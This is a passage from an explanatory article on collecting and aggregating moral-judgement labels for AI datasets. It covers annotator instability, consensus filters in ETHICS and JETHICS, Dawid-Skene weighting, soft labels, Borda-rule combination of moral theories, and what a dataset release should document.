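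Carelessness is unlikely to explain these inconsistencies, because the same people were almost perfectly consistent when the choice was easy. In the second study they also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. On the controversial pairs they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. They were also less consistent when the two patients had nearly equal ratings in a statistical model fitted to all their choices.

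Boerstler and colleagues also compared people with one another. They trained models on participants' answers and had each model predict every possible choice. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of choices, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The real gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably wider than six points, because each single-session model was trained on about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, with no instability, models of different sessions agreed on only 88.6 per cent of choices.

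A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but dropped out before a third session. If those who stayed were more conscientious, the true rate of changed answers may be higher.

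The follow-up also suggests that people waver in different ways. Some relied more and more on the detail that mattered most to them, which could be a sign of settled views or fatigue. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each detail. As Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can't tell from choices alone whether someone reconsidered or was tired, so a researcher who repeats Ana's case should ask anyone whose verdict has changed why it did.

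### Separating three causes of disagreement

With a few repeated items, a researcher can estimate how much of the disagreement in her labels comes from carelessness, how much from people's own instability and how much from lasting differences between them. She needs an obvious case, such as the version in which Ben has already texted that the interview is cancelled, and she needs to ask about Ana's original case twice in one session and again a week later. Suppose that she gets these results for a yes-or-no question:

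| Two answers from | Share that differ | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, obvious case, one session | 2% | 2 points |
| The same person, Ana's case, one session | 6% | 4 points |
| The same person, Ana's case, a week apart | 18% | 12 points |
| Two different people, Ana's case | 40% | 22 points |

Of the 40 points of disagreement, 2 are probably slips, 4 come from wavering within a session, and 12 come from changes over the week. The remaining 22, just over half, come from lasting differences between people. Subtracting the rates this way is valid because, for yes-or-no answers, the share of pairs that differ is twice the variance, and variances from independent sources add.

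The estimates are reliable only if annotators don't recognise Ana's story when they see it again. Those who do may repeat their earlier answer from memory, so the researcher should change the names, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, and put many other stories in between. The obvious case also has less moral detail than the original. People may misread a harder story more often, in which case the estimate of 2 points is too low.

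The direction in which labels change matters too. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators labelled 80 hidden repeats. One kept 61 of her labels and the other kept 67. The first switched into the category "annoying" three times and out of it four times, which looks random. Seven changes in the same direction would probably have meant that her standard had drifted, so her early and late labels wouldn't have been comparable.

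Unusually high stability can also be a warning. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each one, then repeat the task months later. The expert chose much the same boundaries but different labels, and Shvets proposes that if supposedly human labels are as stable as the boundaries, they may come from a language model. One expert is very little evidence, and many people are stable on easy cases. But if an annotator always gives the same labels on cases as close as Ana's, the researcher may want to check whether a chatbot is producing them.

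### How instability limits agreement

Annotators' own inconsistency limits how often they can agree with one another. Suppose that all annotators lean the same way on every story but give their usual answer only 86 per cent of the time, roughly the figure for the controversial kidney pairs. Two annotators agree when both give the usual answer or both depart from it, so they agree 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 per cent, of the time. If the usual answer is "wrong" for half of the stories, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is only 0.52, even though all the annotators share the same views.

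Instability may also have lowered the kappas of 0.32 and 0.36 for decisions in everyday dilemmas. If those annotators were about as unstable as the people who chose between kidney patients, their kappa would have been only about 0.52 even with complete moral agreement. Part of the gap between the observed kappas and 1 would then come from annotators changing their own answers rather than disagreeing with each other. Nobody measured their stability, so the size of that part is unknown.

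Ratings have a similar limit. If each annotator's ratings of a set of stories correlate at 0.66 with her ratings a week later, two annotators with identical underlying views should also correlate at about 0.66. An observed correlation of 0.40 between them would then suggest an underlying correlation of 0.40 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.61. Researchers need to calculate the retest correlation from their own annotators' repeated ratings. They can't use the figure from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which was calculated across people for each dilemma, not across stories for each person.

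Asking the same question several times can raise the limit. An annotator who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give it in at least two sessions out of three about 95 per cent of the time, if her lapses are independent. Three sessions triple the cost, so repetition makes sense only for a few close cases. A cheaper remedy is to offer the answer "the reasons on each side are equally strong". Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who picks a different patient each time may be indifferent and may not have changed her view. If she has to say whether Ana was right or wrong, her answers will look unstable, but with the extra option she can give the same answer every week.

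## Filtering, combining or keeping labels that disagree

Some disagreement about Ana will remain no matter how clearly the researcher words the question or how often she repeats it. The researcher can drop the case, combine the answers into one label or publish all of them. Builders of large moral datasets have often dropped such cases with a consensus filter, which keeps an item only if enough annotators agree on its label.

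### How strict the ETHICS filters are

For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each deontology, justice and short commonsense item, and kept it if at least four agreed. They kept character traits only if all three workers agreed, and kept a set of utilitarian scenarios if a majority of seven workers agreed with all the comparisons between adjacent scenarios. The long commonsense items are Reddit posts with at least 100 votes, of which at least 95 per cent had to support the same verdict.

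These rules differ in strictness. If each annotator independently gives the intended label 80 per cent of the time, all five will give it with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and exactly four will with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.41. An item therefore passes the four-of-five rule with probability 0.74. The table also covers the other small-group rules and two other rates of giving the intended label.

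| Rule | 50% support | 80% support | 95% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| At least 4 of 7 (one pair) | 0.50 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |

A comparison that divides people evenly has a one in two chance of entering the utilitarian task with the intended ranking, compared with one in eight for an equally divisive trait. Longer sets of scenarios are less likely to pass, but the wording of the utilitarian rule leaves it unclear how much less likely. A set of three scenarios has two adjacent pairs. If 80 per cent of people support the intended ranking of each pair, the set's probability of passing is 0.93 when each pair needs its own majority and 0.78 when the same four workers have to agree with both comparisons.

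The Reddit rule is by far the strictest, since a post with 80 per cent support would almost never get 95 votes out of 100. But its votes are not independent, because Hendrycks and colleagues counted each upvote for a comment as a vote for that comment's verdict, and upvoters had just read somebody else's opinion.

The filters also change the level of agreement in the finished dataset. If support is 80 per cent for every item, average agreement with the label among the items that pass is 89 per cent under the four-of-five rule, 100 per cent under the three-of-three rule and 81 per cent under the four-of-seven rule, even though the annotators behave identically in all three cases. High agreement in a finished dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether people agree more about duties than about pleasure or character. To find out, a researcher has to measure agreement before filtering.

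### The same method in Japanese

*JETHICS* follows the ETHICS method with fewer checkers. Crowdworkers wrote examples and labels in Japanese, three or four others checked each one, and the majority decided the final label. *JETHICS* excludes examples on which the checkers were split. The dataset contains 77,896 examples, and the paper reports agreement at the checking stage for each category.

| Category | Examples | Kappa |
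|---|---|---|
| Deontology, roles | 4,940 | 0.78 |
| Justice, impartiality | 5,260 | 0.78 |
| Commonsense morality | 19,963 | 0.74 |
| Deontology, requests | 3,008 | 0.61 |
| Justice, desert | 5,276 | 0.61 |
| Virtue | 19,920 | 0.59 |
| Utilitarianism | 19,529 | 0.18 |

The paper attributes the low figure for utilitarianism to the instructions, under which checkers relied on their own idea of well-being. It adds that quality did not suffer, because the researchers had excluded the examples with significant disagreement. That exclusion is not very reassuring, because three people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority. If "split" means a tie, the rule can remove an example only when there are four checkers.

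However, the labels may be better than the kappa suggests. One published pair compares dry air drying a futon faster with dry air making someone thirsty, and most people would probably agree on which is more pleasant. If the checkers approved nearly every proposed ranking, kappa could be low even though they almost always agreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o also matched 93.4 per cent of the utilitarian labels, which would be surprising if the labels were close to arbitrary. The raw counts of the checkers' answers would show whether kappa is misleading here.

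### What a filter removes

A filter would probably remove Ana's case, but not reliably. Suppose 60 per cent of people think she was permitted to stay and 40 per cent think she wasn't. At least four of five randomly chosen annotators will still agree 42 per cent of the time, and in about a fifth of those times they will agree that staying was forbidden. The dataset would then present a divisive case as clear and label it with the minority's answer.

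Filters also hide minorities who disagree consistently. If a tenth of annotators condemn every broken promise, most stories about justified exceptions will still pass the four-of-five rule with the majority's label, and people who use the finished dataset won't know that this minority exists.

Language models can match the split in people's moral verdicts closely on clear cases but much less closely on divisive ones. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. They asked language models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. The shares were close when at least 90 per cent of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, often because they gave the same answer every time.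 The models failed to show how divided people were, but they didn't necessarily misjudge the divisive cases, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would produce the same pattern.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in most of 25 models that recommended how to behave in various situations. The paper explains that the pattern matters because a model that advises millions of people and always takes the same side of a divisive question pushes them all in the same direction.

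Filtering still makes sense for tests, which need an answer key. A model that disagrees with 52 per cent of people about Ana hasn't made a mistake, but clear items can reveal missing knowledge. In *JETHICS*, for example, GPT-4o classed recommending sweet and sour pork to a colleague with a shrimp allergy as unacceptable, although the dish doesn't normally contain shrimp. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test basic knowledge of this kind, and their filters suit that purpose.

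Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 divisive Reddit posts, on which each side received between 40 and 60 per cent of the votes, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear posts. Given one divisive and one clear post, the best of three models was less certain about the divisive one in 69 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. These were small, early language models, but the design is worth copying. A researcher can keep the items that fail her filter in a separate file, together with the votes. Hendrycks and colleagues released their divisive posts without labels, so users can't see which way each vote leaned.

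### From many answers to one label

A researcher who keeps Ana's case has to decide how to label it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The usual solution is majority vote, which is simple and does little harm if users know how the label was chosen. Machidon and colleagues, for instance, call their majority label a pragmatic comparison point, not moral ground truth.

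The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, gives some annotators more weight than others. A program starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority label. It uses these labels to estimate, for each possible correct label, how often each annotator gives each answer. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

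Suppose the program estimates that Gita is right 90 per cent of the time, that Hugo and Ines are each right 60 per cent of the time, and that the two labels are equally common. Gita says that Ana was permitted to stay, and the other two say it was forbidden. If "permitted" is correct, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If "forbidden" is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The first figure is four times the second, so the program gives "permitted" a probability of 80 per cent, and Gita's answer outweighs the other two.

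*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when annotators make different kinds of errors. The model suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether Ana's words meet the guidelines' definition of a promise. But it assumes that every item has one true label, which is a problem when the labels are opinions. If 60 of 100 annotators say "permitted", 40 say "forbidden" and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the model assigns a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent to "permitted" and treats the other 40 answers as mistakes. The model also estimates reliability from agreement with other people, so it may rate an annotator with unusual moral views as unreliable.

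*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) used a version of the model to estimate "ground truth" for the moral content of tweets and Reddit comments. Assuming a true label is easier to defend there, because deciding whether a tweet appeals to loyalty is closer to describing the text than to making a moral judgement.

A soft label keeps the distribution of answers. Ana's would be 0.6 for "permitted" and 0.4 for "forbidden". During training, a model that gives "permitted" a probability of p has a loss of −(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)), which is lowest when p is 0.6. With the majority label, "permitted", the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. A soft label doesn't record who gave which answer, but researchers who need that information can train a model to predict each annotator's answers separately. Such a model usually has one shared part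 that processes the story and a small extra part for each annotator.

### Which labels work better

The broadest recent comparison is *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 training methods on six datasets. Two simple methods did best overall, training on soft labels and training on every annotator's answer as a separate example. Each clearly beat majority vote in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. On a dataset of about 18,000 Reddit comments labelled with the moral concerns they express, both methods beat majority vote in all 12 combinations, but in seven of them neither was among the best methods.

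*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) also supports using soft labels. Annotators often disagreed about arguments with an unstated premise, and a model trained on soft labels found a larger share of these arguments (0.706) than a model trained without them (0.608). The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

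*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found no significant benefit from soft labels for hate speech. Three annotators had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal.

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong, hateful/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
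| Each annotator separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels and that the annotation has to change. But they scored all three models against the majority label. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so 58 per cent is less of a failure than it looks. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) had already criticised researchers for proposing ways to learn from disagreement and then testing them on single labels. The fall in misplaced confidence may be the more useful result, because a model that reports low confidence on Ana's case can pass it to a person.

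Improving predictions of individual annotators' labels can similarly worsen predictions of the combined label. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns. Adding a component for each annotator to the model raised its score for predicting individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100, but it did substantially worse than an ordinary model at predicting the combined label. Some annotators had labelled none of the same tweets as others, so averaging the predictions for all 23 meant predicting how annotators would judge tweets unlike any they had seen.

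Part of the gain is automatic, since a model without information about who is answering has to predict the same label for everyone. The result still shows that annotators' differences are partly predictable, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise. But the differences aren't necessarily moral, since someone who consistently misunderstands "loyalty" is also predictable.

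Knowing which annotator gave which answer can nevertheless improve soft labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The three best systems for predicting the distribution of answers first predicted each annotator's answer and then combined the predictions. The winning team's results improved a great deal with examples of an annotator's earlier answers and hardly at all with demographic details. On the two datasets in which annotators had explained their answers, the explanations also helped. None of the datasets concerned moral judgements. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether such systems can predict the answers of new annotators.

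Identifying divisive cases remains difficult. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-based model at ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones. Using soft or individual labels mainly changed which comments the models got right, not how closely they matched the annotators overall.

The small number of annotators in most datasets may partly explain this. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses 100 answers to each of 3,113 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the answers and measured how much of the benefit of training on all 100 remained.

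| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution of answers | Identifying which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The exact figures may not hold for moral questions, but the same pattern appeared in a smaller test on whether chatbot conversations were safe. Ten annotators may be enough for a researcher who wants a rough estimate of the share who would choose each label. If she wants a model to recognise that Ana's case is divisive, she should plan for 20 to 50. She can save money by starting with five and adding more only for the cases they disagree on.

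### Why frameworks need separate labels

Combining the utilitarian, deontological and virtue labels into one overall score for Ana is a problem because they have different units, or none. Suppose that staying has a welfare total of +6 on a scale from −50 to +50, and that the researcher codes "forbidden" as −10. The sum is −4, so Ana should have driven Ben. If annotators had used a scale from −500 to +500 instead, the same welfare judgement would be +60 and the sum would be +50, so Ana should have stayed.

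Rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1 hides the problem, because it assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters as much as the gap between "required" and "forbidden". No annotator said that. Traits are even harder to include, because "compassionate" describes Ana but doesn't rank her options.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask a related question about what someone should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. She could follow the theory she finds most probable, but then a theory with 40 per cent of her confidence would overrule two rivals with 30 per cent each, even if both rivals favoured the same act. She could also multiply the value each theory gives an act by her confidence in that theory and add up the results. This works like an expected value calculation, but it requires a common unit of value for all the theories.

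In 2016, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested using a voting method, the Borda rule, to combine moral theories that only rank the options. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The decision-maker weights these scores by her confidence in each theory and adds them up.

Suppose she has 60 per cent confidence in a theory of duty that favours staying and 40 per cent in a utilitarian theory that favours driving. Staying scores 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, and driving scores −0.2, so staying wins. Now she notices that Ana could also have driven by a slower back road, which both theories rank just below the main road.

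| Option | Theory of duty (60%) | Utilitarian theory (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | +2 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Drive, main road | 0 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Drive, back road | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Driving by the main road now wins, although neither theory's assessment of staying or of the main road has changed. The main objection to the Borda rule is that, as here, the result can depend on how finely someone divides the options. MacAskill responds by giving similar options less weight. If each road counts as half an option, the totals for the main road and staying become 0.3 and 0.2, so the gap shrinks but the winner stays the same. This approach also requires someone to decide which options are similar.

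Annotators' labels are also hard to combine. Duty labels often produce ties because several acts can be permitted, and trait labels don't rank the acts unless the researcher also asks what a virtuous person would do. The labels don't show how much confidence each theory deserves either. If 60 per cent of annotators cite Ana's promise, that doesn't mean deontology has a 60 per cent chance of being true. A dataset should therefore keep the labels separate. Anyone who needs a single decision can combine them later if they publish the weights and check whether other reasonable weights would change the result.

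### The full record for Ana and Ben

All the numbers in this record are invented. In the story, the stranger had a broken leg and was in pain, and the ambulance took 40 minutes. Ana had promised "I'll drive you" and texted Ben from the roadside. Ben had a fair chance of a job he needed. A hundred annotators gave their own opinions.

| Part of the record | Answers |
|---|---|
| Better outcome for everyone | Staying 48, driving 31, equally good 12, can't tell 9 |
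| Deontic status of staying | Required 22, permitted but not required 46, forbidden 24, can't tell 8 |
| Compassionate | Yes 88, no 4, not enough evidence 8 |
| Unreliable | Yes 27, no 52, not enough evidence 21 |
| Main reason for the deontic status | Stranger needed help 51, promise 21, Ben's need for the job 14, something else 8, can't say 6 |
| Deontic status a week later (40 people asked again) | Same 31, stricter 4, more lenient 5 |
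| Annotators | Online workers in the United States; 49 lean liberal, 27 lean conservative, 24 neither; 12 have taken an ethics course |

Different users can take different labels from this record. Someone building a test of basic knowledge could require 80 per cent agreement, which would keep "compassionate" and drop everything else. Someone training a model on duties could use all four shares as a soft label. A psychologist might want to know how the 31 people who preferred driving judged Ana's duty. Their individual answers could show that 17 called staying forbidden, 12 called it permitted and 2 couldn't tell. The totals in the table can't show this, so the researcher should publish each person's answers as well.

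### What a release should document

ETHICS and *JETHICS* both come with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and contents. Datasheets are useful but can miss a lot. In the *JETHICS* datasheet, the answer to the question about errors and noise is "No", although the paper reports the kappa of 0.18. The files Leonardelli and colleagues released are closer to what a moral dataset needs, because they include the individual answers and annotator IDs for each item alongside the single label and the soft label.

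A release of moral labels should include:

- the full text of every story, including those that a filter removed
- the exact questions, answer options, instructions and qualification test, and whether annotators gave opinions, made predictions or applied a theory (and which version of it)
- every individual answer, with an annotator ID, the date and the story's position in the session
- repeat answers, and agreement on each question before filtering
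- the rule for filtering or combining answers, and how many items it removed
- how the researcher recruited and paid the annotators, and what she knows about their backgrounds
- any part that a language model played in writing stories or suggesting answers
- the uses for which the labels are valid, and the likely misuses.

Individual answers can reveal annotators' moral and political views, so the researcher should get their consent before publishing the answers, replace names with random IDs, and give ages in ranges. Even with a random ID, an annotator may be identifiable if they are the only one over 70 who has taken an ethics course.
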